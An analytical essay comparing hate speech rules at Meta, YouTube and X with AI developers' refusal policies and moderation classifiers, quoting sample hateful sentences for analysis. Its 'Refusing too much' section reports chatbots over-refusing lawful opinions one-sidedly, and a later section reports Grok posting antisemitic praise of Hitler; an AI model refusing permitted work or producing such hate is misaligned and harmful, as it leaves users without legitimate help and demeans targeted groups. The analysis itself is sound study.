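Tier 1 includes comparing people to insects, germs or savages, calling them terrorists or sexual predators, hoping that they fall ill or die, and using slurs against them. It also includes stereotypes historically linked to violence, such as the claim that Jews control the media. Tier 2 includes calls for exclusion or segregation, insults about character, intelligence or worth, and some swearing.

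Meta protects refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers only from Tier 1 attacks, so "Immigrants are cockroaches" breaks the rule but "Immigrants are stupid" does not. Tier 1 also has an exception for groups that the speaker describes as violent or sexual criminals. A user may therefore call Muslim terrorists savages, but not Muslims in general.

Users may also call Islam false or dangerous. This is nearly Waldron's distinction between a belief and the people who hold it, and Lepoutre's objection about the Danish cartoons applies here too. Meta makes one exception, which is to remove an attack on a belief, practice or institution if the attack is likely to lead to "imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination" against the people connected with it. Meta considers whether there is an election or a conflict, whether the group has recently suffered violence, and sometimes whether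 the speaker holds a position of authority. These considerations resemble the Rabat factors.

Meta allows users to repeat slurs and other people's hate speech when they are clearly condemning or reporting them, and to use slurs about themselves. It may remove a post if the intention is unclear. Moderators sometimes misapply this rule. In a real case of sentence F, they removed a drag artist's video over a word that the performer was using self-referentially, which the rule permits. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* standard for advertisements forbids slurs in any context, so moderators don't have to judge the advertiser's intention.

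### What Meta changed in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta renamed its "hate speech" rule "hateful conduct" and rewrote much of it. A comparison with the previous text from Meta shows these main differences:

| Kind of statement | Before | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing people to faeces, filth or cancer | Tier 1 | Not listed, though insults about dirtiness are in Tier 2 |
| Calling women property, or transgender people "it" | Tier 1 | Not listed |
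| Denying that a group exists | Tier 1 | Not listed |
| Calling a group thieves | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| "I hate" or "I don't like" a group | Tier 2 | Not listed |
| Calling one group better than another | Tier 2 | Tier 2 only for "unsupported comparisons" of inherent intelligence |
| Calling people mentally ill or abnormal because of gender or sexual orientation | Tier 2 | Expressly allowed |
| Arguing that women should not be soldiers, police officers or teachers | Tier 2 | Expressly allowed; also for gay people, if the argument is religious |
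| Excluding people by sex or gender from toilets, sports or certain schools | Tier 2 | Expressly allowed |
| Arguing for a group's imprisonment | Not listed | Tier 2 |

The last row shows that Meta also tightened the rule in places. At least some of the deletions let users post things that were banned before, rather than leaving moderators to remove the same posts under a more general clause. Platformer's *Inside Meta's dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* quotes guidance to moderators that gives "A trans person isn't a he or she, it's an it" as an example of what users may now write.

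When Meta moved "thieves" to Tier 2, it removed a protection from immigrants, because that tier does not cover them. The current text is also inconsistent about contempt. Its introduction says that Meta removes "expressions of contempt or disgust", but the detailed list mentions only statements that a group makes people sick. A moderator could therefore reasonably either remove a post that says "I hate Muslims" or leave it up.

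Meta also deleted its explanation that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion", which is a harm-based reason, and may "promote offline violence", which is an incitement-based one. The definition of slurs still refers to exclusion and intimidation. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, reported that every mention of offline violence had gone, but one remains in the definition of harmful stereotypes.

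### The arguments over the change

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited "recent elections" as a reason for the change, according to Fortune (2025). In the rule, Meta justifies letting users call gay and transgender people mentally ill by referring to "political and religious discourse" and to the casual use of words like "weird". A serious argument for the change is that voters and legislators disagree about who may use which toilets and play in which sports, and a company that removes one side's posts is taking part in the dispute.

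Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told The Intercept (2025) that Meta's new rules were no more neutral than the old ones and pandered to one party. The text of the rules supports her claim about neutrality. It allows users to call people mentally ill because they are gay, but not because they are Christian or Black, although religion and race are also subjects of political argument.

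Meta could reply that some people oppose transgender rights because they think being transgender is an illness, so forbidding the claim would forbid their argument. This reply resembles Dworkin's objection to hate speech laws, which has less force against a company. It also doesn't explain why users should be free to call a person "it". The permissions for sports and toilets are much easier to defend, because they concern policies that people can discuss without insulting anyone.

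Platformer reported that Meta wanted to moderate less and to bring its rules closer to the views of the incoming Trump administration. A political motive would give users reason to expect another rewrite when the government changes, though it would not make the new rule wrong.

### The Oversight Board's response

The Oversight Board published its first decisions to address Meta's changes on 23 April 2025. Its summary of the 11 cases, *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, says that the new rule did not affect their outcomes. The Board still criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, without saying publicly whether it had first examined their effects on human rights.

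The Board made 17 recommendations. One was to assess how the new rule might harm LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and people in poorer countries, and to report progress every six months. Another was to delete the word "transgenderism". PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) reports that the Board thought legitimate rules must use neutral terms. Meta's current text still contains the word. Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* lists the assessment of effects on immigrants as "Assessing Feasibility", a status that doesn't commit the company to carrying it out.

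A majority of the Oversight Board let Meta keep up two videos, one of a transgender woman being confronted in a women's toilet and one of a transgender athlete winning a race. The majority thought the posts concerned public questions and were unlikely to incite imminent violence or discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass* called the decision disastrous and quoted the LGBTQ organisation GLAAD on the irony of allowing the posts while objecting to the term "transgenderism".

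In two other cases, a majority of the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove anti-migrant posts that appeared before the 2024 European elections. A Polish party's post used a racist term, and a German post portrayed immigrants as gang rapists. The majority thought Meta could consider how such posts accumulate on its platforms. The minority would have allowed removal only if the posts incited likely and imminent violence and discrimination. It also denied that the German post was about all or most immigrants.

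This is the same dispute as the one between Waldron's comparison of hate speech to pollution and the Rabat test, but applied to a private company. The majority's view suits a platform better than a criminal court, because Meta can see thousands of similar posts and doesn't have to punish any one author for their combined effect. But cumulative harm could justify removing almost any hostile post about immigrants, so the majority's view needs a separate limit on which posts count.

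Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the Board is itself becoming more permissive. The transgender cases fit that claim but the migrant cases do not, so this one batch of decisions is weak evidence of a trend.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Meta's usual measures are of little help in judging the effect of the change. Meta reports how often users see posts that violate its rules and how many posts it acts on. If it stops counting "I hate" statements as violations, both figures can fall even if users see the same posts as before, or worse ones.

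At the same time, Meta began relying less on automatic detection to enforce its rules. A fall in removals could come from the narrower definition, weaker detection or a real decline in hateful posts. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to apply the same definition to random samples of posts from before and after January 2025, including posts that nobody reported. Meta has the data to do this, but it also has an interest in a reassuring answer. Groups that campaign against the change have the opposite interest, and a survey of their own supporters would probably overstate how much users' experience had worsened.

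### YouTube and X

YouTube's rule gives more weight to how content affects its audience. From 2008 to 2014, YouTube forbade content that attacked or demeaned protected groups, and in late 2014 it changed this to content that "incites hatred" against them, according to The Future of Free Speech. The current *Hate speech policy* forbids content whose purpose is to encourage violence or incite hatred. It also lists other violations, several of which are about dignity. For example, users may not compare a group to animals or claim that it is mentally inferior, whatever the effect on viewers.

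YouTube's list of protected groups includes veterans and victims of major violent events, whom Meta does not list. Tubefilter's *YouTube's removal of "gender identity" from hate speech rules* (2025) reports that YouTube dropped "gender identity and expression" from its list. The list still includes "gender", but the policy does not make clear whether that covers gender identity.

X has the shortest rule, which forbids users to "attack other people" on the basis of listed characteristics, including gender identity. In its fuller policy, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025), X expresses particular concern about abuse that silences "historically marginalized" people. When the company was still called Twitter, it gave a different reason for banning language that dehumanises religious groups, saying that such language increases the risk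 of offline harm.

X differs from the other platforms more in how it responds to violations than in how it defines hate speech. X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) describes labels that restrict a post's reach, which the company first used only for hateful conduct. X may keep a labeled post out of search results and other users' timelines, or stop people from liking and sharing it, without deleting it. Restricting reach suits an incitement-based conception of hate speech, because a post that few people read can incite few people. It does much less for someone who receives the abuse in a direct reply.

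All three companies mix the conceptions, as these phrases from their rules show:

| Platform | Dignity-based | Harm-based | Incitement-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "dehumanizing speech" | slurs that create "an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" | "could incite imminent violence" |
| YouTube | claims that a group is "physically or mentally inferior" | penalties for a creator who repeatedly "insults, and abuses a group" | "incite hatred" |
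| X Corp. | content that "shames, or degrades others" | abuse that may cause "emotional hardship" | behaviour that "encourages others to harass" |

The phrases in the last row come from X's rule on abuse and harassment, which overlaps with its rule on hateful conduct. Mixing conceptions of hate speech this way lets a company remove a post on whichever ground is easiest to establish. This also makes it harder to predict which posts break the rule, because a post that is harmless under one conception may break it under another.

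### Sentences A, B and C under Meta's rules

Sentence A, "Serve your country, burn down a mosque", falls mainly under a separate Meta policy on violence and incitement, both before and after the change. The hateful conduct rule fits less well because a mosque is not a person, although its exception for attacks on institutions could apply at a tense moment. Enforcement is a bigger problem here than definition. During the British riots of summer 2024, Meta left up three posts that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims, and the Board unanimously overruled the company.

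Sentence B, "Arabs out of France", clearly broke the old rule, which mentioned "expelling certain groups". The current rule gives "No X allowed!" as its example of general exclusion, and sentence B is close enough that a moderator should probably still remove it. But Meta now says it leaves room for calls for exclusion in discussions of immigration, so the author has a new defence. "Immigrants out of France" was permissible under both versions, because exclusion is in Tier 2. On YouTube, sentence B would count only if it incited hatred or promoted supremacism, since the company does not list calls for exclusion as a separate violation.

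Sentence C, the claim that a named group is inherently inferior, clearly violated Meta's old ban on "statements of inferiority", a phrase Meta has since deleted. Meta would probably still treat the sentence as an insult about worth. If the claim is about intelligence, however, its truth becomes an issue, because the current rule forbids only "unsupported" comparisons, and an author can cite even a bad study as support. YouTube prevents this defense by refusing documentaries that claim there is present-day scientific evidence of a group's inferiority.

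### How European law re-enters

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risk of spreading illegal content. It leaves the definition of illegal hate speech to other laws. On 20 January 2025, two weeks after Meta's change, the EU incorporated a revised version of a voluntary 2016 code on illegal hate speech into the Act's framework. The European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025) lists Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X and TikTok among the signatories. The largest platforms may count following the code as an appropriate way to reduce their risks, which gives them a reason to sign.

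The EU's revised code of conduct for online platforms has no single definition of hate speech. It covers whatever counts as hate speech under the national laws that implement the EU's 2008 Framework Decision, or under any other national provision (Lacourt, 2025, *Revised code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*). It can therefore cover attacks based on sexual orientation in countries whose laws do, although the Framework Decision does not mention them.

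Mor and Shany contrast this growing European control with Meta's looser approach in the United States. The two operate partly at different levels, since Meta applies its new rule worldwide and handles national law separately. A user in the EU who thinks a post is illegal can send Meta a legal removal request, even if the post complies with the hateful conduct rule. Similarly, X may withhold a post in one country after a valid request from an authority there, but leave it visible elsewhere. But the code does not oblige Meta to restore the protections it dropped. In a country where it is lawful to call gay people mentally ill, Meta can leave up posts that do so.

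## What do AI developers forbid their assistants to write?

Meta's hateful conduct rule applies to posts people have written, whereas an AI assistant writes the text itself, so its developer has to decide in advance which requests it should decline. Some developers write a refusal rule for the model, others rely mainly on a usage policy for customers, and a few publish both.

### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, had little on hate. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate" among the defaults, which developers and users could override. The February 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), forbids hateful content aimed at protected groups, including slurs, insults and language that "demeans or dehumanizes" them. The assistant may still discuss such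 content critically or for education, and it may transform text that the user supplies, for example by translating a racist leaflet.

This wording is mostly dignity-based. The assistant does not have to predict whether anyone will be hurt or stirred to act.

The worked examples settle some disputed points. The assistant should refuse to write an essay arguing that Christians should be in concentration camps. Christians are a majority in many countries, so the rule evidently protects dominant groups too. It also applies to essays. The assistant should not write an advert that says "no white people" but may write one that says "no parents". Both adverts exclude people, but the list of protected characteristics includes race and not parenthood. Other lists make different choices, and American housing law, for instance, protects families with children.

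In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced this version, OpenAI also said that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion. The two positions are compatible if discussing an idea differs from writing propaganda for it. The assistant can explain who claimed that a group was inherently inferior and what was wrong with their evidence, but should not turn sentence C into a poster. The distinction is less clear when a history student asks for the best speech a eugenicist of the 1920s could have given, because the purpose is educational but the speech would be a persuasive version of sentence C.

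OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe four revisions to the document between September 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the hate rule. One revision replaced the old refusal style with "safe completion", in which the model gives whatever help it safely can. A user who asks for a leaflet against immigrants might get one about immigration policy instead of a bare refusal.

The largest revision came on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document reorganised around five values, one of which is harm minimisation. OpenAI's short summary, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions changes to some behavioural defaults but does not list hate among them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, but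 complained that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases. The older example about camps for Christians has the same problem, and a worked answer for the eugenicist's speech would be more useful.

### Anthropic's policy and constitution

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has a usage policy for customers and a separate "constitution" for the model. An early version of the policy forbade hate speech that "could cause harm", which is harm-based wording with a low standard of likelihood. The version in force since November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, speaks of "hateful behavior" instead. Under the heading "Do Not Incite Violence or Hateful Behavior", it forbids customers to:

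- incite, facilitate or promote violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour;
- give material support to people or organisations associated with these;
- facilitate or promote violence or intimidation against individuals, groups, animals or property;
- engage in or promote discrimination based on protected attributes, including race, religion, caste and disability.

The verbs "incite" and "promote" make this mainly an incitement-based rule. But it never defines "hateful behavior", so a customer has to guess whether writing a contemptuous pamphlet is hateful behaviour or only promotes it. Sentence A, "Serve your country, burn down a mosque", plainly breaks the rule because it promotes violence against property. Sentence B, "Arabs out of France", promotes discrimination based on ethnicity. Sentence C is less certain, because a claim of inferiority does not itself recommend any action.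 Writing it would probably still break the rule, but only if Anthropic counts the claim as hateful behaviour or as support for discrimination.

Other clauses in the same policy cover some of what this one leaves out. Customers may not shame or humiliate individuals, which covers direct abuse of a person. They also may not spread "deceptive or misleading information about a group". The word "misleading" could cover a leaflet of accurate but one-sided crime figures, but it is unlikely to cover a single figure like sentence E.

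The policy also limits who may use Claude to look for hate speech. Anthropic allows content moderation, but forbids customers from using its products to identify content "to censor on behalf of a government organization". A social network can use Claude to check posts against its own rules, but a ministry could not use it to list posts to suppress unless it had one of the special contracts that Anthropic offers some government customers.

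Anthropic published Claude's current constitution in January 2026. Its short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to make biological weapons, does not include hate speech. Claude has to weigh requests for hate speech case by case, and the considerations include creative expression, political freedom, equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. The constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best way of responding to all of them, which amounts to treating likelihood as a rate. Nobody can look up what Claude will do with sentence B, because the answer depends on the model's judgment.

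### Google, xAI and DeepSeek

Google's guidelines for its Gemini app are the most specific of the remaining three. Gemini should not produce calls to attack people, statements that dehumanise people or advocate discrimination on the basis of a legally protected characteristic, or suggestions that a protected group is inferior. The last item almost describes sentence C. Google's policy for customers is broader. It forbids content that facilitates "hatred or hate speech" but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

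Elon Musk's company xAI, the maker of the assistant Grok, took a lighter approach. Its January 2025 acceptable use policy required customers, among other things, to obey the law and not to promote serious harm to human life, but it had no separate clause on hate speech. For a long time, xAI's instructions to Grok revealed more about the company's intentions than the policy did.

Of the five developers, the Chinese company DeepSeek has the broadest wording. Its terms of use forbid content that is hateful or offensive, that discriminates on grounds such as race or religion, or that may distress, embarrass or upset another person. Taken literally, this would cover a negative restaurant review, since it may upset the owner. The rule is also the most clearly based on harm, and it covers hurt feelings, which Waldron wanted to leave out.

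Chinese developers must also follow state rules. Since August 2023, these have forbidden generative AI services to produce content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination, or that threatens state power. A technical standard of February 2024 set out how developers should test for this. They had to keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and show that it refused at least 95 percent of them. They also needed at least 500 that it should answer, and it could refuse no more than 5 percent of those. The second requirement is useful because a model that refused everything would pass the first. But the standard treats ethnic hatred and subversion as the same kind of risk, so a high score doesn't show that a model handles hate speech well.

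The table shows how each text would apply to a user who wants the sentence for a poster. The entries are interpretations of the rules, not test results.

| Developer | Main conception in the wording | A: "burn down a mosque" | B: "Arabs out of France" | C: a group is inherently inferior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dignity-based | Forbidden | Probably forbidden, by analogy with the "no white people" advert | Forbidden as demeaning |
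| Anthropic | Incitement-based, with a ban on promoting discrimination | Forbidden as promoting violence | Forbidden if it promotes discrimination, as it seems to | Probably forbidden, but no clause mentions it |
| Google | Dignity-based and incitement-based | Forbidden as a call to attack | Probably forbidden as advocating discrimination | Expressly forbidden |
| xAI, 2025 policy | None stated | Forbidden if the fire would endanger life | No specific rule | No specific rule |
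| DeepSeek | Harm-based, with a ban on discrimination | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The rules give more similar results in easy cases than their wording suggests. Differences in how they define hate speech would matter more for a courteous essay on average differences between groups. Such an essay might use no demeaning language and call for no action, but could still upset many readers.

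### How a written rule reaches the model

Developers use several methods to make a model follow their published rules, and a failure in any of them can lead the model to write text that the rules forbid.

The oldest way to teach a model a rule is human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI intended its first Model Spec partly as guidance for the people doing this work. The model then learns the rule only from their choices, so if they interpret "demeaning" differently, it learns a blend of their interpretations.

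Developers can also use the text of the rules in training. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it, and Anthropic then trains the model on the rewrite. In December 2024, OpenAI described a related method that teaches a model the wording of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering.

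A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or a customer places before the conversation. It requires no training, and a company can change it in minutes. A separate classifier may also block a request or an answer. Anthropic warns customers in its policy that its real-time safeguards may block some outputs, and adds that a block does not by itself mean the customer broke the policy.

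*SpecEval* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers follow their developers' published rules, using more than 100 statements from those documents. A model wrote prompts to test each statement, and the developers' own models judged the answers. This is a modest standard, since a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules when the company's own model is the judge. *SpecEval* still found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent between providers.

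That result covers all kinds of behaviour, so it does not measure how often models break the rules on hate. A judge from the same company may also share the blind spots of the model it is judging. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Refusing too much

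An assistant can also fail by refusing what its rule allows. In early 2024 the Future of Free Speech, the think tank that had traced the growth of platforms' hate speech rules, gave popular chatbots 140 prompts on controversial subjects, asking for opinions that many people find offensive but that are generally lawful. The chatbots refused about 40 percent of the prompts. They would not write a post against letting transgender women compete in women's events, but most would write one in favour.

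The lopsidedness of the refusals is more troubling than the 40 percent figure. Whether a given refusal was mistaken depends on one's view of the prompt. But when a chatbot argues only one side of a question on which legislatures are divided, its developer has taken a side, perhaps without intending to. None of the three conceptions requires such one-sidedness, and even Meta's rule now expressly allows the argument that the chatbots would not write.

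When the group repeated the exercise in 2025, the chatbots refused less often. The drop is consistent with OpenAI's statements on open discussion and its move to safe completion, but neither round of testing could show whether either caused it. Even the 2025 results now describe an earlier generation of chatbots. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026. A current test would also have to count partial answers, because a model may write a weaker essay than the user asked for instead of refusing.

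### Grok and the American order

xAI's Grok shows what can happen when a developer pushes hard for fewer restrictions. Grok has an account on the social network X, where users can question it publicly. On 8 July 2025, it posted praise of Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped the account from replying in text and later apologised.

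xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a change to its instructions that had been active for about 16 hours. The changed instructions included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and a direction to match the tone of the post it was answering. Neither mentions Jews, but a bot that copies the tone of an antisemitic post will produce antisemitism, and the first instruction removed a reason to avoid offensive replies. The explanation is plausible, though it came from the company responsible, and it doesn't explain why the model's training did so little to prevent the posts.

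A user who wrote the same posts would have broken X's rule on hateful conduct. The episode did little lasting damage to xAI's standing with the American government. Within a week, the Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, and similar ones with its competitors.

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. It also criticizes a model that would not make images celebrating the achievements of white people but would make them for other races.

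The order does not mention refusal rules on hate speech, and a company that sells nothing to the government can ignore it. Its effect on such rules probably depends on whether they protect all groups alike. OpenAI's example of the "no white people" advert would be easy to defend under the order. A rule that protected only vulnerable groups, as Lepoutre and Bousquet prefer, would be much harder to defend, however good the philosophical case for it. The government has therefore taken a position on this contested question, at least for its own purchases.

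In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put the order into their contracts. Vendors must supply documents such as their acceptable use policy, and the order lets them meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing their system prompts and specifications. This usefully rewards developers for publishing their rules, but it doesn't make "neutral" any easier to define. Refusing to write sentence C depends on the judgment that people are equals, and someone who rejects that judgment could call it ideological.

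### Should an author follow a stricter rule than a host?

Many people feel that an assistant should follow a stricter rule than a social network because it is at least partly the author of its text, whereas a network hosts what other people write. There are reasonable arguments for this view. Refusal, unlike removal, leaves the user free to write and publish the text himself. A company is also more responsible for text that its own product composed. American law protects platforms from most liability for their users' posts, but it is doubtful whether this protection covers text that a company's model generates.

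The quantity of text matters too. If Bousquet is right that hate speech lowers people's standing as it accumulates, a tool that can write a thousand different leaflets in an afternoon can do more harm than one bigot writing alone.

On the other hand, writing a sentence for somebody is different from asserting it. A novelist who gives a racist character racist lines has not insulted anyone, and translating *Mein Kampf* does not make someone a Nazi. Refusal can also do more harm than it seems to, because a user who struggles to write may depend on the assistant to put a lawful opinion into decent prose. If the few assistants that most people use all refuse to write the same opinion, people who hold it are at a disadvantage in public argument. The tests on transgender athletes suggest that this worry has some basis.

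"Author" seems to cover too many different jobs for one rule. When Grok replies on X in its own name, no user decides whether to publish the reply, so xAI should be responsible for it as a newspaper is for its editorials. The rule for such replies should be at least as strict as the host platform's. When an assistant drafts a speech for a user, the user decides whether to deliver it, so the developer has good reason to allow more, especially in political argument. An assistant adds least when it translates or summarises a text the user already has, so OpenAI is right to make an exception for transformed text. Anthropic's constitution makes a similar, more general distinction by holding Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what someone instructs it to do.

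This still permits a developer to set a stricter rule than a host's for some drafting, because an assistant adds help and volume. That reason applies much more to campaigns and polished propaganda than to a single rude sentence. It doesn't support refusing a subject altogether or helping only one side.

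## How does a classifier apply a definition?

Two kinds of classifier check an assistant's answers or a platform's posts. Trained classifiers rely only on the labelled examples they learned from, while policy-conditioned classifiers take the written definition as input with each text.

### Learning a definition from labels

To train a classifier, a company writes a definition and annotators use it to label thousands of texts. The model gives each text a score, and the training process repeatedly adjusts the model to bring its scores closer to the labels. The trained model can then score texts that nobody has labelled. Someone chooses a threshold, and the software flags every text that scores above it.

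OpenAI offers developers a free classifier of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), its training data included real texts stripped of identifying details, expert labels and synthetic examples. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. The score measures the model's confidence that the text belongs in the category, not how bad the text is, so a mild insult that is plainly about religion may score higher than a vicious one in obscure slang.

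OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, puts a text in the "hate" category if it "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on any of eight protected characteristics, including religion, disability and caste. "Incites" and "promotes" fit the incitement-based conception. "Expresses" fits none of the three conceptions neatly, because it describes the content but not why it is wrong. A separate category covers hateful content that includes violence or serious harm towards the group. Hateful remarks about chess players fall under harassment, another category, which requires no protected characteristic.

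This wording differs from OpenAI's refusal rule, which forbids language that "demeans or dehumanizes". Sentence C, the claim that a named group is inherently inferior, clearly breaks the refusal rule. It is debatable whether a calm version of it "expresses hate", and the classifier's output will depend on how annotators labelled similar sentences.

Training examples can determine what a classifier treats as hate speech without anyone changing the written definition. To reduce bias, OpenAI wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a group, such as Latinos, or an object, such as a black blanket. It labelled the sentences about groups as hateful and those about objects as safe, so that the model would not flag text just because it contained words like "black". But the templates also trained the model to classify calling a group selfish as hate, a rule that is not in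 the written definition.

OpenAI reports that 69,000 synthetic examples improved an earlier version's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score combines precision, the share of flagged texts that belong in the category, with recall, the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and reduces recall, so the score covers every possible threshold. A perfect classifier would score 1. The current model scores 0.790 for hate and 0.950 for sexual content. The test labels determine which texts count as belonging in a category, so a high score cannot show that the labels follow the written definition.

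### Moving the threshold

Suppose a children's game and a newspaper use the same classifier and the same definition, and the classifier gives sentence B, "Arabs out of France", a hate score of 0.62. The game blocks the sentence because its threshold is 0.5, while the newspaper publishes it among the readers' comments because its threshold is 0.7. If the game's owner also raised the threshold to 0.7, the game would allow sentence B and everything else that scored between 0.5 and 0.7. That might include a history lesson that quotes the slogan and a racist joke unrelated to immigration.

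Developers have little to guide their choice of threshold. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one developer asked how to choose a threshold and another asked OpenAI to publish the one it uses for its own flag. Some software also lets developers make the filter stricter than OpenAI's flag but not more lenient. For example, the package described in Mozilla.ai's guide *OpenAI Moderation* rejects a text if OpenAI has flagged it or if its score in any category exceeds the developer's threshold.

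A model upgrade can also change the verdict, even if the threshold stays the same. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and it warns developers that rules based on the scores may need recalibration. If sentence B scored 0.74 after an upgrade, the newspaper would start blocking it under the same threshold. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

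### Reading the definition with the text

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a policy-conditioned classifier in two sizes that anyone can download. The developer puts a written policy in one part of the prompt and the text to be judged in another. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then outputs a label. The output can also include the rule the text broke and an explanation.

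If the policy forbids "calls to exclude people from a country because of their ethnicity", the model should flag sentence B. If the developer replaces that clause with "calls for violence against people because of their ethnicity", the model should let sentence B through, since the sentence does not mention violence. Verdicts on slurs should stay the same if another clause covers slurs. Editing a clause is a more precise change than moving a threshold. To make the same change in a trained classifier, the developer would have to relabel the relevant examples and retrain it.

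OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria and borderline examples. It warns against words like "generally" and "usually", and says developers should state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, work best, although the model can handle much longer ones. A platform that shortens a long rule to fit has to decide which examples and exceptions to drop, and those cuts may change the definition.

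The guide contrasts gpt-oss-safeguard with models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which have their categories built in. A developer who wants to use somebody else's categories can paste them into gpt-oss-safeguard's prompt. *CourtGuard* (2026), for example, gave the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model the safety policies of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. OpenAI also supplies some ready-made policies. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set for teenagers, which covers subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals but has no policy on hate speech.

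OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which gpt-oss-safeguard had to apply several policies to each text at once. The larger version got every label right for 46.3 percent of the texts, compared with 32.5 percent for the general model OpenAI built it from. The measure is strict because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. A model that was right 93 percent of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only about 48 percent of the time, if its errors were independent. The gain over the general model suggests that developers can train a model to follow policies better. The test scores OpenAI's policies together, so it gives no separate figure for hate speech.

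OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels may still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on everything. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI deals with the second problem in areas such as biology and self-harm by using small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and an internal policy-reading model to review only that. A platform could do the same for hate speech, but the written policy would then apply only to texts that the first classifier had picked out. That classifier might miss a coded phrase like sentence D, which the policy-reading model could have identified.

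### Do trained classifiers learn the written definition?

*DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) checks whether classifiers learn what their datasets' definitions say. It records what the definitions in six widely used English datasets include, exclude or leave open. One criterion is incitement. Another is insults to a group, which is the closest to the dignity-based conception. No criterion covers injury to the targets. The table compares the six definitions with OpenAI's hate category.

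| Definition | Does it cover insults to a group? | Incitement to what? | Does it protect dominant groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hate category | Only if they "express hate" | Hatred | Not stated |
| Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset | Yes | Hatred, violence | No |
| Talat and Hovy | Yes | Hatred, violence | No |
| Measuring Hate Speech Corpus | Not stated | Hatred, violence, discrimination | Yes |
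| Davidson | Yes | Hatred, violence | Not stated |
| Founta | Yes | Hatred | Not stated |
| HateXplain | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

Khurana and colleagues trained two kinds of language model on each dataset and tested them on HateCheck, a collection of short, simple sentences written to test hate speech classifiers. They labelled each sentence by the group it attacked, how it referred to the group and what it might incite, so they could change the expected answer to suit each definition. Because the sentences are simple, the researchers expected at least 80 percent accuracy on anything a definition clearly covered.

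Most of the classifiers did not fully apply their dataset's definition. Those trained on the Davidson dataset recognised incitement to violence but did only moderately well on incitement to hatred and insults to groups, which the definition also covers. Some of the failures had a technical cause. Three datasets have an extra label for texts that are offensive or abusive but not hateful, and accuracy generally rose when the researchers removed it. But if the definitions had shaped the classifiers, those trained on datasets with similar definitions should have been better at recognising hate in each other's texts, and they were not.

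Classifiers trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset performed best, but they flagged attacks on white people, which the dataset's definition excludes. They may have learned to associate the word "white" with hate, since 746 of the training texts containing it were hateful and 394 were not. Many of the hateful ones claimed that white people were superior. The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus uses a definition that protects dominant groups, but classifiers trained on the corpus missed attacks on men. Annotators had labelled one text calling men trash as hateful and two others as not hateful, so the classifiers had no consistent rule to learn from those examples.

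### Do models apply a definition they can read?

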